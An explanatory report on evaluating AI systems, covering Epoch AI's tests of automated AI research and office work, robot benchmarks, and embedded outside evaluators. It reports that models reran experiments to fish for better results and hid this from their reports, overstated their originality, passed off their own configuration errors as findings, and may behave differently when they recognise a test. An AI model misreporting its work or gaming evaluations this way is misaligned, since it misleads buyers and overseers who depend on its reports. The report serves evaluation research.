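Leading developers say they are building AI systems that can do AI research. Epoch AI tested one part of this by asking models to invent a way of training other models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper describing it.

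On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The models' own reports gave a much better impression of their work. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from random variation, the same selection effect that a vendor exploits by showing its best run. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention them. Both models also overstated the originality of their methods. Owen and Bye could correct the results only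 because they had the full record of the experiments and the models' reasoning. A buyer who sees only an AI agent's final report is less able to check its claims.

The comparison set a high bar in one respect, because it measured the models against a published success and left out the researchers who tried other ideas and failed. The test shows that the models did not match a good human result, but it does not show that a typical researcher with the same budget would have matched it.

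Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished the report, and the paper was probably in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several poor results. Neither fully matched the original, which suggests that implementing the method was also difficult. To test whether later models can invent a method, Epoch AI will need a new paper that is not in their training data.

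### Office tasks graded by hand

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Staff graded the work by the standards they apply to one another.

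*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the items on the grading lists. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

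In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a new round in November with newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

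Eleven tasks are too few to reliably show small differences between models. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The finding that "none met the standard" also excludes a simple chart-making task, which Epoch AI dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. The result also reflects one employer's standards, and another employer might accept less.

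The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work. In its Remote Labor Index, agents attempt freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test began. The index gives no credit for work that falls slightly short, but Epoch AI's grading does, so the same work could score 80 percent under Epoch AI's grading and close to zero on the index.

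### Two robots and two success rates

Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. These success rates don't show that Google's system is about one and a half times as good, because one was measured on production lines and the other in a simulation.

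| | Google DeepMind | Artificial Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reported the result | The developer | An independent tester |
| Robot | Physical | Simulated |
| Controlled by | Models made for robots | General-purpose language models |
| Work | Picking and packing car parts | Ten different tasks |
| Success | 96% | 61% for the best model |

A system that engineers have prepared for one job should do better at that job than a general model does at ten different jobs. The simulation may also be easier or harder than a factory, depending on how realistic it is and how the parts are laid out.

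The two percentages may not measure the same thing. If a robot handles each part correctly 96 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through a box of twelve without an error about 61 percent of the time, so both scores could describe the same robot. A manufacturer would need to know what counted as one attempt, whether people stepped in to help, and how long the robot ran. To compare the two systems, it would have to test both with the same parts, robot and definition of success.

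Google's demonstration is still good evidence that its robot can do this work on a real production line, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse with thousands of different products.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a developer's records can easily answer some questions that others cannot, such as how many attempts came before a published result. Two developers have recently given outside evaluators internal access.

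On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

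Judging by these terms, METR has broader access at Anthropic, since an evaluator with access like an employee's can follow up on something unexpected. An agreed scope can be just as good if it covers the right records, but an assessor might need permission to look beyond it. However, OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, which may notice different problems because they use different methods.

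Both companies have much less control over publication than Evolv had over the stadium test, but redactions and delays still matter. A company could justify removing instructions for an attack much more easily than removing the rate at which its safeguards failed. Readers can judge redactions better if the report marks each one and gives the general reason for it. A short delay gives the company time to fix a security flaw. But developers now replace models within months, so a report that is delayed for long could come out after customers have moved to the next version.

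Paying an evaluator can give a company influence even without a veto, because an evaluator that depends on the income may avoid upsetting its client. For earlier evaluations, METR took no fee from AI companies, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. A fee does not have to compromise an evaluator. National banks provide most of the funding for their main US regulator, but they cannot stop paying if they dislike a report. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on this point, because Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires the company to keep giving it access.

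Embedded evaluators could also examine records of ordinary use. These records matter because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively found. But the organisations involved specialise in safety, so a hospital or benefits office should not expect them to test a model on hospital or benefits work.

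### What carries over from hospitals and purchasing

Once a buyer has chosen a particular use, it can test a frontier model much as it would any other product. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge notes can decide what counts as a serious error, collect notes the developer has never seen, run the model for a month without using its summaries in care, and have doctors check the results. It can repeat the test when the developer updates the model. The US government's contract clause similarly lets agencies put their own questions to the product they have bought.

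The hospitals' methods are less useful for judging a general-purpose model as a whole. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model could measure its accuracy on all patients admitted over a certain period. There is no similarly natural set of cases for a model that people use to write programs, translate letters and plan holidays. Anyone who gives such a model an overall score has to decide how much each kind of work counts, and that decision can change which model ranks first.

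Suppose one model succeeds on 90 percent of programming tasks and 60 percent of scanned forms, and a second succeeds on 75 percent of the programming tasks and 80 percent of the forms. In an office where four fifths of the work is programming, the first model will succeed on 84 percent of tasks and the second on 76 percent. In an office where four fifths of the work is forms, the first will succeed on 66 percent and the second on 79 percent. A shared laboratory could tell four hospital groups which sepsis model to choose, but to advise these two offices on a general-purpose model, it would have to measure programming and forms separately.

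Regulators have a similar difficulty, because the FDA reviews a medical device for its intended use and a frontier model has no single intended use. A regulator can still examine a medical product built on the model, and the product's maker would have to supply the evidence for that use. The regulator could also test the model itself for specific dangerous abilities, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, without trying to judge everything else the model does.

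A disappointing result is also harder to interpret for a general-purpose model than for the sepsis model, which calculates its score the same way at every hospital using the same version. A general-purpose model may do much better with clearer instructions, suitable software or more time, so testers need to report these conditions beside the score. OpenAI reported the time per task in its results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. The times came from simulations, so a buyer would still need to measure how long its own tasks take.
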